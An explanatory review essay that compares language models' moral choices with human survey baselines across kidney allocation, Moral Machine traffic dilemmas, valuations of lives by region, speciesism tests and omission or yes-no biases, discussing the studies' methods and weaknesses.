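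The 97% figure also makes the stated reasons look like stronger evidence than they are. For the two GPT models, the reasons came from explanations written for the user, because OpenAI doesn't release the models' internal reasoning. Hosseini and colleagues classified the reasons by keyword search, and they acknowledge that some of their fairness categories would fit almost any defence of a random choice.

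The preference for random choice could also come from the original training text, which includes a large literature on medical ethics. Hosseini and colleagues tested no base models. Running the vignettes on both base models and their post-trained versions, as Wang and colleagues did with hiring decisions, would show whether the preference appears before post-training.

### Bias against blamed patients, or a judgement of desert

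People's preference for Patient A could be a bias that is weaker in the models, or it could reflect a fair consideration that the models' choices leave out. The survey can't show which, because a majority can be wrong about what is fair.

*Ethics of making patients responsible* argues that counting patients' responsibility would require doctors to blame them, which conflicts with the ethical basis of the doctor-patient relationship. Doctors may also be unable to tell what a patient knew, or how much control the patient had over an addiction. Chan's participants found it less unfair to count habits when they thought people had more control over those habits. On some moral theories, past behaviour is irrelevant in itself, and only what the transplant will achieve matters.

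The other view is that somebody has to go without, and it is fairer if that is the person who took the risk. *Responsibility and Priority in Liver Transplantation* (2009) discusses a well-known version of this argument from 1991, when Alvin Moss and Mark Siegler proposed that patients whose liver disease results from alcohol might fairly get lower priority for a transplant. Chan and colleagues add that giving priority to someone else is different from punishment, because almost everybody agrees that a patient who is to blame should still get a kidney that nobody else needs. If people knew about such a rule, it might also discourage harmful habits.

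*From sufficient health to sufficient responsibility* examines an intermediate position, in which responsibility counts unless counting it would leave the responsible person below some minimum level of health. This doesn't settle the kidney vignettes, because whoever misses out will probably die within a year, so one patient will fall below any reasonable minimum whatever the doctor decides.

When B didn't know the risk and couldn't easily have found out, 62% of people still gave the kidney to A. This is the strongest evidence that people's choices reflect more than desert, since B hardly deserves to lose a kidney over a risk like that. They may have disapproved of smoking or drug use in itself, or doubted that a former smoker's prospects were as good. A version in which B's habit is known to have no effect on the kidneys or on recovery would help to separate these explanations. If most people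 still chose A, neither desert nor medical prospects could easily justify the choice.

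## Whose life to save by age, sex, status or nationality

The kidney surveys had at most a few hundred participants each. A far larger human baseline comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and somebody will die whichever way it goes. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

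Each dilemma showed the car staying on course in one outcome and swerving in the other, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Six factors concerned who would live: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, women or men, younger or older people, fit or large people, and people of higher or lower status. The other three factors were whether the car had to swerve, whether it spared passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. A full session had 13 dilemmas, two for each of the first six factors and one completely random.

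A dilemma about sex paired a female doctor with a male doctor. One about age paired a girl with a woman or an elderly woman, never a man. For status, the main analysis compares only executives with homeless people. The website randomly chose which outcome appeared on the left and which on the right, so a habit of clicking on one side could not be mistaken for a preference.

### Calculating the effect of one factor

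Awad and colleagues report an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each factor, which is the average change in the chance of being spared when that factor changes and the others vary at random. In a hypothetical example, 200 dilemmas set women against men, with one side always crossing legally and the other illegally.

| | Dilemmas | Women spared | Men spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women cross legally, men illegally | 100 | 75 | 25 |
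| Men cross legally, women illegally | 100 | 35 | 65 |
| Total | 200 | 110 (55%) | 90 (45%) |

Among people who cross legally, women survive 75% of the time and men 65%, a difference of 10 points. Among those who cross illegally, the figures are 35% and 25%, also a difference of 10 points. The AMCE for sex is the average of the two differences, or 0.10. Subtracting men's overall survival rate from women's (55% minus 45%) gives the same result, because women and men cross legally equally often. The same answers give an AMCE of 0.40 for crossing legally, because legal crossers survive in 140 of the 200 dilemmas (70%) and illegal crossers in 60 (30%).

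An average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the difference between how often visitors spared one side and how often they spared the other, written as a fraction, with the other factors averaged out. The AMCE for age was 0.49, which means that visitors spared the younger side about 74.5% of the time.

Visitors most strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for women over men, fit people over large people and executives over homeless people.

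These visitors chose to play an online game, so they don't represent the world's population. Almost 493,000 of them answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and no group defined by these answers reversed any of the nine preferences. Preferences differed more between countries. Those for the young and for people of high status were much weaker in a group of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. They were much stronger in a group made up mainly of Latin American countries, which also strongly favoured women and fit people. A model that differs from the world average could therefore be close to the average in one region.

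Some of these preferences also conflict with official guidance. In 2017, a German ethics commission proposed that self-driving cars should not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. A model that ignored age would follow that rule but differ from most people's choices.

### The same dilemmas given to models

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, turned the pictures into text and told GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". All four usually chose one. Takemoto left out a larger version of Llama 2 because it almost never did. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 favoured women more strongly than people did. They also mildly favoured large people over athletes, the opposite of the human preference.

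bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the comparison to 52 models. The table gives examples of how their AMCEs for four traits compare with the human ones.

| Preference | People | Amplified | Matched or reduced | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women over men | 0.1 | GPT-4 (0.4), Claude 3 Opus (0.7) | GPT-4o (0.1) | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B (below −0.1), Vicuna 13B (−0.2) |
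| Younger over older | 0.5 | | GPT-4o (0.2), GPT-3.5 (about 0) | |
| High over low status | 0.3 | | Gemma 7B (0.3) | Claude 3 Opus (−0.3) |
| Fit over large | 0.2 | | GPT-3.5, January 2024 version (0.1) | GPT-4 and GPT-4o (−0.1), Gemini (−0.3), Claude 3 Opus (about −0.5) |

In dilemmas about sex, an AMCE of 0.1 means sparing the women 55% of the time, 0.4 means 70% and 0.7 means 85%. The paper gives the human figure as 0.1 but in one place as 0.3. Claude 3 Opus favors women more strongly than people do by either figure.

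As with the kidney patients, a larger gap such as GPT-4's may reflect more consistent choices, not a stronger preference.

Updates did not consistently bring the models closer to people. GPT-3.5's preference for women fell from 0.5 in March 2023 to 0.2 in January 2024, but Claude 3.5 Haiku was further from people than Claude 3 Haiku.

### What a single distance hides

To rank the models, bin Ahmad and Takemoto combine the nine AMCEs into one distance from people. With *m* for the model's AMCE on a factor and *h* for the human one, it is

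*D* = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + (*m*₂ − *h*₂)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²].

GPT-4 differed from people by about 0.3 on each of five factors (species, number of lives, sex, legal crossing and fitness) and by 0.4 on whether to save pedestrians or passengers. The squares of these six differences add up to 0.61, which gives a distance of 0.78. The paper reports distances of 0.6 to 0.8 for the different versions of GPT-4.

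The distance is calculated from squared differences, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 amplifies a human bias or reverses it. On sex, GPT-4 has the same preference as people, but stronger by 0.3. On fitness, people prefer to save fit people while GPT-4 slightly prefers to save large people, which is also a difference of 0.3. Each difference adds 0.09 to the total.

A model that chose at random would be at a distance of roughly 1.1 to 1.2 from people, calculated from the rounded figures in the paper. Random choices give an AMCE of zero on every factor, so their distance is the square root of the sum of the squared human values. GPT-4 is clearly closer to people than that. Claude 3 Opus, at 1.2, is about as far from people as random choices are, although it has strong preferences of its own. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B also scores 1.2.

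*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) covers 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and about 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The distance between models and people fell as models got larger. It was proportional to size to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large.

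Models that reason before answering were also closer to people, especially among small models. The published coefficients imply that reasoning reduces the distance by about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters but only 9% for one with 100 billion. Once Takemoto accounted for size, newer models were no closer than older ones, though nearly all the models tested came out in 2024 or 2025.

Species, number of lives and age account for almost four fifths of the squared distance between people's choices and a coin toss. A larger model could move closer to people just by saving humans and bigger groups more reliably, even if its bias by sex became worse. So a smaller distance from people doesn't show that larger models treat women, older people or the homeless more as people do.

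### Preferences that came from the labels

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that the program Takemoto used to generate the dilemmas in 2023 didn't distribute the groups evenly between the two answers. In the dilemmas about sex, answering "Case 1" saved the men 6,249 times and the women 2,126 times. A model that always answered "Case 2", regardless of the dilemma, would therefore save the women about 75% of the time.

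The same calculation for the other traits, using the published counts, shows what such a model would appear to prefer.

| Preference | Always "Case 2" | People |
|---|---|---|
| Women over men | +0.49 | 0.1 |
| Younger over older | +0.51 | 0.5 |
| High over low status | −0.50 | 0.3 |
| Fit over large | −0.49 | 0.2 |
| More lives over fewer | −0.50 | 0.6 |
| Humans over pets | +0.51 | 0.6 |

A lean towards "Case 2" would seem to amplify the preference for women and invert those for status and fitness, which are also the most striking differences between the models and people. PaLM 2 fits this pattern especially well. In Takemoto's first study, it favoured women, humans, large people and people of low status, and slightly favoured saving fewer lives. When Takemoto asked why it had saved the smaller group, its answer was often that fewer people would die. A model that leaned towards "Case 2"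 and then made up a reason could produce all these results.

Both later studies generate dilemmas the same way, so the fault may have affected them too. In the 52-model study, the two small Gemma 2 models whose results were furthest from people's scored −0.4 on number of lives and 0.6 on species, close to what a model would score by always answering "Case 2".

Oh and Demberg generated balanced dilemmas and gave them to seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 still favoured "Case 2", choosing it in 59% of dilemmas and "Case 1" in 33%. In the unbalanced dilemmas, a bias of that size would raise its apparent preference for women by about 0.14 and lower its apparent preference for fit people by about the same amount. That is enough to explain why GPT-4 seemed to favour large people, but it explains only about half of the difference between GPT-4 and humans in how strongly they favoured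 women. With balanced dilemmas, even the models with the most consistent preferences showed no clear preference on fitness.

GPT-3.5 chose the two labels almost equally often, so the fault can't explain why it favoured women more than people did. The fault also can't fully explain Claude 3 Opus's figure of 0.7, because the labels alone could produce at most 0.49.

### Answers that changed with the wording

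A model's preference may be unstable even when the dilemmas are balanced. Oh and Demberg also tested four open models with 16 versions of the prompt, whose differences should not affect the answer. They swapped the order of the outcomes, replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", or changed the punctuation between sections. The table shows how often each model's answers changed.

| Model | Average share changed, "Case" labels | Average share changed, "(A)" and "(B)" | Same answer in all 16 versions |
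|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 58% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 41% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 25% | 12.6% |

Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements can't be upheld. Their evidence is strong for the three small models. Mistral 7B, for example, changed its answer in 78% of dilemmas when the two outcomes swapped places, so it was mostly choosing a label rather than an outcome.

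The case against the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, is weaker. Giving the same answer to all 16 versions of a dilemma is a very strict test. Llama 3.1 70B passed in about 13% of dilemmas, which is the rate expected of a model that gives its usual answer 88% of the time, independently for each version. Some of the changes may also be random, since the models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and the identical prompt was never repeated to measure that variation. The model could clearly follow the task, because it chose correctly almost every time when one outcome killed nobody.

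Oh and Demberg tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only with the original wording, and relabelled the options only for open models. Lin's review, discussed earlier, incorrectly describes the effect of relabelling as a result about GPT models.

Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent in saving more lives and in saving humans over pets, neither of which concerns bias between groups of people. Mistral 7B also showed some consistency on both.

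The evidence that models differ from people is stronger for some traits than for others. The weaker preference for the young is fairly well supported for GPT-3.5, because the fault in the dilemmas barely affected that model. The amplified preference for women is probably real in some models, but these studies did not test GPT-3.5 or Claude 3 Opus on the reworded prompts. The evidence is weakest for the inverted preferences on fitness and status. bin Ahmad and Takemoto interpret them as protection of vulnerable groups, but a habit of answering "Case 2" would produce the same results. Running each dilemma in both orders on the models that showed these inversions would be a simple way to tell which explanation is right.

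### Harming a woman or a man

The traffic dilemmas are about whom to save, but Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, asked GPT-4 whether it was acceptable to harm somebody to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The model answered each question 20 or 50 times, each time in a new conversation, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The last two rows come from a longer story in which a bomb expert can get the code that disarms the bomb only by beating an innocent person. The figures for violence between people of the same sex were calculated from the reported differences.

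| Action | Against a woman | Against a man |
|---|---|---|
| Harass | 1.00 | 3.34 |
| Abuse | 1.00 | 4.20 |
| Torture | 4.25 | 4.74 |
| Physical violence by a man | 1.75 | 3.85 |
| Physical violence by a woman | 3.10 | 6.40 |

GPT-4 rejected harassing a woman every time but was fairly neutral about torturing her. It rated killing one person for the same purpose at 3.61. When Fulgu and Capraro asked it to rank the acts by how wrong they were, it ranked killing and torture as worse than abuse and harassment, and it treated women and men alike.

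They attribute the bias to post-training that emphasized violence against women. This would explain why the victim's sex mattered so much for harassment and abuse but had no significant effect for torture. Training could have taught GPT-4 to reject any sentence about harassing or abusing a woman, regardless of the rest of the sentence. But they didn't test a base model, so the bias could also come from the pretraining text.

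The short questions may also have asked GPT-4 to judge two different acts, because "abuse a woman" may suggest sexual violence more strongly than "abuse a man" does. The story about the bomb expert avoids most of this problem by describing the same physical violence for every victim. GPT-4 still rated violence against the woman 2.1 points less acceptable when a man committed it and 3.3 points less when a woman did. This is good evidence that the victim's sex affected GPT-4's ratings, although it comes from a single story.

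The study had no human participants, but it cites research on people. Visitors to the Moral Machine slightly preferred to spare women, which is in line with the study's results for victims. In a 2017 experiment by Capraro and Sippel, the sex of the person doing the harm made no difference to people's moral judgements, whereas GPT-4 rated the same violence 1.35 to 2.55 points more acceptable when a woman committed it. Only 13% of people in another cited survey considered rape worse than homicide, but GPT-4 objected more strongly to harassing a woman than to killing somebody.

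These comparisons suggest that GPT-4 amplified a human tendency to protect women and added a bias about perpetrators that people may not share. The comparisons can't show how much GPT-4 amplified that tendency, because the people answered different questions on different scales.

More recent models also choose by personal traits when given no other information. Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026), in *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, asked nine models to choose among three people in dilemmas such as whom to rescue from the sea or throw out of a sinking hot-air balloon. The prompts described the three only by traits such as age, race, gender or disability. All nine models showed significant biases over 50,400 answers. Open models tended to favour marginalised groups, while closed ones tended to favour mainstream groups. This study had no human participants either, so it can't show which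 of these biases people share.

### Exchange rates between lives

Nationality is not one of the Moral Machine's nine factors, but other studies use a model's answers to many simple choices to estimate how much it values lives in different countries. The best known is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025). According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), *Utility Engineering* had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes and reported how many lives in one country a model would trade for one life in another.

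The method assumes that each outcome has an average utility *μ*, a number for how much the model favours it, and that this value varies randomly from one choice to the next by an amount *σ*. The chance that the model picks outcome A over outcome B is then

P(A over B) = Φ[(*μ*A − *μ*B) / √(*σ*A² + *σ*B²)],

where Φ converts the difference into a probability using the normal curve. If the two utilities are equal, the model picks A half the time. If it picks A 84% of the time, A's utility is higher by one unit of the combined variation. A computer searches for the utilities that best fit all the choices at once.

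An exchange rate is the ratio of two utilities. If preventing a death has a utility of 3 in one region and 2 in another, the exchange rate is 1.5. Researchers would read this as one life in the first region being worth one and a half in the second, assuming that saving two lives has twice the utility of saving one.

The ratio also depends on where zero is. The choices reveal only differences between utilities, so adding 1 to every utility would leave every choice the same but change the ratio from 3/2 to 4/3. Trhlik and colleagues set zero as the utility of the outcome "no change".

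They tested whether the rates stay the same when the model does a different task. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, compared 50 outcomes. Fourteen of these were averting one death or adding one year of life in each of seven regions, and the others concerned money, animals, world events and AI. Each model chose between outcomes in answer to a plain question and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. It judged every pair 20 times in each context, ten with each outcome listed first.

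The broad ranking of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. The exchange rates changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest.

That figure covers all kinds of outcomes, so it doesn't estimate lives in one region against lives in another. For human lives against large sums of money, the highest rate was about 1.9 times the lowest. Both figures compare the highest and lowest of five estimates, which would differ somewhat by chance even if context had no effect. For a typical pair of contexts, the rates differed by a factor of 1.55.

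The ranking of outcomes about human life is more relevant to nationality, and how stable it was across contexts depended on the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation between any two contexts was at least 0.96. For Alibaba's Qwen3, it fell to 0.42 between the two contexts that differed most. A claim that Qwen3 values lives in one region above those in another may therefore hold only for the task used to measure it.

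In a separate test, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has cooler people. All five favoured richer countries more when asked a plain question, without any task, than on average across the contexts. Plain questions don't reveal a truer preference, and an audit that used only them would have overstated this bias for most of the other tasks.

Trhlik and colleagues compared models only with one another, so their rates can't show whether any model amplifies, reduces or inverts a human bias about whose lives matter. If a model's rate between two regions is 1.5, for example, people's rate might be higher. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same pairs and calculate their rates in the same way. The participants should also make their choices while writing the same kinds of text, because people's answers, like models', may depend on the task.

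## Saving a person or saving animals

Visitors to the Moral Machine usually saved humans over pets, but their choices don't show why. They may have valued humans for their minds, for the longer lives ahead of them, or simply for being human. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) defines speciesism as giving a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species. Somebody who saves a human over a dog isn't necessarily speciesist, because the human is also more intelligent, but they probably would be if they made the same choice when the animal had exactly the same mental capacities as the human.

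In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave seven models three tests that people in the US had taken in earlier studies. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3, and each answered every question 50 times.

| Test | People | Models | Effect on the human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to animals (1 to 7, higher is more speciesist) | 3.6 | 1.8 to 3.3 | reduces |
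| Save one person or some dogs (−15 to +15) | Adults 9.9, children 0.2 | 13.4 to 15.0 | amplifies |
| Save one person or some pigs (−15 to +15) | Adults 12.3, children 4.6 | 14.3 to 15.0 | amplifies |
| Save a human or a chimpanzee with equal mental capacity | 77% to 78% chose the human | No preference | removes |

A study that used only one of these tests could have concluded that models are less speciesist than people, more speciesist, or not speciesist at all.

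### Agreeing with statements about animals

The attitude scale, from Caviola et al. (2018), has six statements, such as "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to". Respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, and the score is the average. Llama 4 Maverick scored 3.3, close to the human average, while the other six models scored between 1.8 and 2.5. Jotautaitė and colleagues call the models' attitudes slightly less speciesist than people's, but those six scored roughly one or more human standard deviations below the human average.

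The statements are openly about ethics, and a model gives up nothing by agreeing that chimpanzees deserve legal rights. Post-training that rewards socially desirable answers could therefore lower the score without changing any decision about an animal. Models' answers were less sympathetic to animals when Jotautaitė and colleagues asked about everyday habits. They gave 17 models 1,003 statements that the researchers considered speciesist, including one from somebody who loves a new pigskin jacket. The models labelled 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong. No people judged these statements, so we don't know whether people would have condemned more or fewer.

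### One person or a hundred dogs

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks et al. (2021) asked 222 adults and 207 children aged 5 to 9 to imagine two sinking boats whose passengers can't swim. In some versions, one boat carried one person and the other carried 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs or pigs. In others, one boat carried one animal and the other carried 2, 10 or 100 people. Participants could choose one boat to save or answer "can't decide".

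Each dilemma is worth log₂(2*x*) points, where *x* is the number of passengers on the fuller boat. Saving one person instead of one dog earns 1 point, and saving one person instead of 2, 10 or 100 dogs earns 2, 4.32 or 7.64 points. Somebody who always saves the person therefore scores

1 + 2 + 4.32 + 7.64 = 14.96.

Somebody who always saves the animals scores −14.96. A score of zero means valuing a person and a dog equally, so participants get no points for saving the larger group. The logarithm keeps the largest numbers from completely dominating the score, but the dilemma with 100 animals still accounts for half of the maximum. An adult who saves the person in every dilemma except the one with 100 dogs scores 7.32.

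Four of the seven models got the maximum score for favouring people over dogs every time, and six did so for people over pigs. Children favoured people far less consistently. Between one person and 100 dogs, 71% of children chose to save the dogs, while 61% of adults chose to save the person.

Because 61% of adults favoured the person even against 100 dogs, a model that always gave the adults' most common answer would score 14.96. The models' higher scores may therefore reflect more consistent choices rather than a stronger preference, as with the kidney patients. The test also can't measure how much the models value a person, because a model that would save 101 dogs over one person gets the same score as one that would save the person over a million dogs.

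Preferring the person doesn't prove speciesism either, because, as Jotautaitė and colleagues point out, a human may have a longer life ahead or other people who depend on them. Participants who thought animals were much less intelligent than humans favoured humans more strongly. But children and adults rated the intelligence of dogs and pigs similarly and still chose very differently, so beliefs about intelligence can't fully explain the adults' preference.

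### A human and a chimpanzee with the same mental capacity

To separate the effect of species from that of intelligence, Caviola and colleagues asked 250 adults about humans and chimpanzees who were dying of a disease, when there was only enough medicine to save one of two individuals. All the humans had a mental impairment, and both species included individuals with lower and higher mental capacity. Those with lower capacity were not self-aware and could not plan or tell right from wrong. Those with higher capacity had some language and a basic moral sense, and could make simple plans. The researchers stressed that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same mental capacities, and that all the individuals could suffer equally.

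Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely save the first) to 7 (definitely save the second), where 4 meant that both choices were equally right. The human averages below come from the original study because the appendix to *Speciesism in AI* swaps two of them.

| First or second individual | People | Median model | Range of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or chimpanzee, both lower capacity | 2.08 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
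| Human or chimpanzee, both higher capacity | 2.05 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Lower-capacity human or higher-capacity chimpanzee | 2.65 | 6.20 | 4.00 to 7.00 |
| Higher-capacity human or lower-capacity chimpanzee | 1.72 | 1.02 | 1.00 to 4.00 |
| Higher-capacity or lower-capacity human | 3.24 | 1.76 | 1.00 to 4.00 |
| Higher-capacity or lower-capacity chimpanzee | 2.89 | 1.26 | 1.00 to 4.00 |

When the human and the chimpanzee had equal mental capacity, every model answered 4 all 50 times. When the chimpanzee had the higher capacity, five of the seven models favoured the chimpanzee, the opposite of people's preference. Llama 4 Maverick answered 4 in all six dilemmas, so its answers did not vary with mental capacity.

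Models siding consistently with the majority could explain the result for the boats, but it can't explain this difference, because most people chose the human in all four dilemmas that involved both species, including 66% when the chimpanzee had the higher capacity. People did give capacity some weight. In a second experiment, which included imaginary chimpanzees at least as intelligent as a typical human, 70% favoured the human when capacities were equal and 53% when the chimpanzee's were higher.

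The models' attention to capacity also affected their choices between two humans. Most people (67%) said saving either one was equally right, but six of the seven models favoured the human with the milder impairment. Models with less species bias showed more disability bias on this test.

### Mental capacity or whatever the question highlights

Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models value mental capacity rather than species. This would explain why the models saved people from the boats, since humans are normally more intelligent than dogs and pigs. It would also explain why they had no preference when a chimpanzee was equally capable, and why they mostly answered "can't decide" between one dog and one pig, which have similar intelligence. People favoured the dog over the pig.

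They also acknowledge a rival explanation, that models give weight to whatever trait the question highlights. The disease test describes mental capacity at length and includes little else about the individuals. A model might respond the same way to a morally irrelevant trait if the question highlighted it.

An experiment with newer models shows how strongly a prompt can affect decisions about animals. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) had nine models drive tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could run it over without using extra fuel or swerve, which usually used 2 units of fuel out of about 200. When the instructions listed morality among the things the crew would be scored on, without mentioning the treatment of animals, five of the six reasoning models ran over fewer than 6% of the animals. When the instructions didn't mention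 morality, all six ran over more than 84%. Adding four lines about how the tractor works to the instructions that mentioned morality raised the share for Claude Sonnet 5 from 3% to 18%. Adding irrelevant text of the same length made no difference.

The tractor results show that a prompt can determine whether a model acts on a moral consideration. Two other results, however, suggest that models don't favour every trait a prompt describes. The sinking-boat questions state the number of passengers as prominently as their species, yet the models ignored the numbers. In the kidney vignettes that Hosseini and colleagues used, the patients differed only in a harmful habit, and most models chose between them at random. The rival explanation remains plausible in a narrower form, in which models act on a highlighted trait if it looks like an acceptable moral reason. Mental capacity could look like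 one because philosophers often treat it that way.

Replacing mental capacity with an irrelevant trait would distinguish between the two main explanations. Researchers could keep the disease test's structure but describe "higher" and "lower" grip strength at the same length, without mentioning the individuals' minds.

| Individuals | If models value mental capacity | If models follow the highlighted trait |
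|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee, equally strong | Save the human | No preference |
| Weaker human and stronger chimpanzee | Save the human | Save the chimpanzee |
| Weaker human and stronger human | No preference | Save the stronger human |

A second version could mention mental capacity only briefly, among details such as age and weight. If the models still chose the more capable individual as often as before, the long description would not be the cause of the original result. Jotautaitė and colleagues propose a design of this kind, which varies several relevant and irrelevant traits independently and measures how much each one shifts the choice.

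Another useful test would be to have models choose between saving one human and saving 100 chimpanzees with the same mental capacities. A model that gives species no weight should save the chimpanzees. People should take all these tests too. Part of a human baseline already exists, because Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, in *Becoming speciesist*, varied species and cognitive capacity separately in dilemmas about humans and monkeys, with children and adults in the US and Spain.

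### Old answers and familiar questions

The human answers come from studies published years before the models took the tests, and Jotautaitė and colleagues assume that the tests were in the models' training data. If the models had memorised the results of *Humans first*, they would have favoured the human over an equally capable chimpanzee. But the training text probably also includes the philosophical argument behind the test. Since Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* in 1975, critics of speciesism have argued that putting a human before an animal with the same capacities is a prejudice. A model that recognised this argument could give the answer it supports and still favour humans in a less familiar case.

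Researchers don't appear to have repeated the three tests on models released in 2026. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) reviews several newer benchmarks that instead score what models write about animal welfare. Its own benchmark tests whether a model booking a trip avoids activities that harm animals when nobody has mentioned the harm. Brazilek and colleagues compared the travel results with their own for the four models given both tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the four when booking trips and worst when driving the tractor.

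### Attitudes, choices and actions

Low scores on the attitude scale are consistent with the models' choices in the boats, since a person can believe that chimpanzees deserve legal rights and still save a human first. Among people, though, those with higher scores on the scale favoured the human more strongly in the disease test. It's unclear whether the same is true of the seven models when capacities are equal, because they all gave the same answer. DeepSeek-R1 had the least speciesist attitudes of the seven but still scored 14.5 out of 14.96 for favouring people over dogs in the boats.

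Other evidence suggests that a model's questionnaire answers predict its behaviour poorly. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that models' scores on a questionnaire about moral values such as care and fairness had weak or even negative correlations with what the models did.

Forced choices may not predict behaviour well either. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, choose between outcomes such as saving different numbers of animals of various species. They used these choices to rank the outcomes for each model, and the ranking correctly predicted about 94% of the model's other choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won a competition. Language models judged the texts without knowing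 which outcome was at stake, and preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the models were told directly to try harder, those texts won 77% of comparisons.

The result means that a strong preference in the sinking-boat scenario isn't enough to show that a model will work to protect people, or neglect animals, in a different task. But a writing competition is very different from a rescue, and a model could choose consistently whom to save without writing better essays for the same cause.

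## Preferring inaction in moral dilemmas

Unlike the sinking-boat and kidney questions, many dilemmas offer a choice between stepping in and letting events take their course. People often prefer harm that results from doing nothing to equal or smaller harm from acting, a tendency called omission bias. *Action and inaction in moral judgments and decisions* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) replicated a classic 1991 experiment on this bias with 313 people.

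A respondent with a yes-no bias changes their decision when the same choice is reworded to swap what "yes" and "no" mean. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. The table extends this example to four versions. In the last two, the person is already sitting with the roommate when the call is about to start.

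| Situation | Question | Someone who always helps | Someone who never acts | Someone who always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave the call to help? | Yes | No | No (doesn't help) |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | No | Yes | No (helps) |
| With the roommate | Do you leave to join the call? | No | No | No (helps) |
| With the roommate | Do you stay with the roommate? | Yes | Yes | No (doesn't help) |

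A "no" to the question about leaving the call could come from indifference to the roommate, a preference for inaction or a habit of saying "no". Telling these apart requires answers to the other versions of the question.

Omission bias isn't always a mistake. Many people believe that killing is worse than letting die, and someone with that view could reasonably prefer inaction. A yes-no bias is harder to defend, because the situation and the options stay the same when the question is reworded.

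### People and models on the same dilemmas

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in three studies. In Study 1, they gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative US sample and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Thirteen dilemmas set the benefits of a choice against a moral rule, for example in decisions about assisted suicide or whistleblowing. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, as when a household decides whether to save water in a drought.

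In the 13 moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and they did so more often than people did. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that this was true whether or not the action broke a moral rule, so strict rule-following can't explain it.

The models were more altruistic than people in the nine problems about the common good. But 404 Media's figures for questions about helping others, averaged below, show that a result like this can depend on which option requires action.

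| Chose the altruistic option | When it required action | When it required doing nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Four models | About 50% | 99.25% | About 75% |

The models would look no more altruistic than people if helping always required action, but twice as altruistic if it always required doing nothing. The average suggests that they were about 25 points more altruistic than people and also preferred inaction.

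For Study 2, Cheung and colleagues recruited 474 people and reworded the dilemmas. The models again showed a stronger omission bias than people did, and most also leaned towards "no", so their advice changed with the wording. GPT-4o was the exception, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*.

Study 3 repeated the test with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The models showed both biases again. According to 404 Media, the average difference between the "yes" and "no" wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. Cheung and colleagues describe the lean towards "no" as a bias that people don't have, so the models were not amplifying a human bias here.

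The studies did not test whether people follow a model's advice to do nothing, so they do not show how much that advice affects people's decisions.

### Three versions of Llama 3.1

Study 4 compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to find the source of the two biases: the base model, the chatbot and Centaur, which other researchers trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. The chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases, while the base model and Centaur did not.

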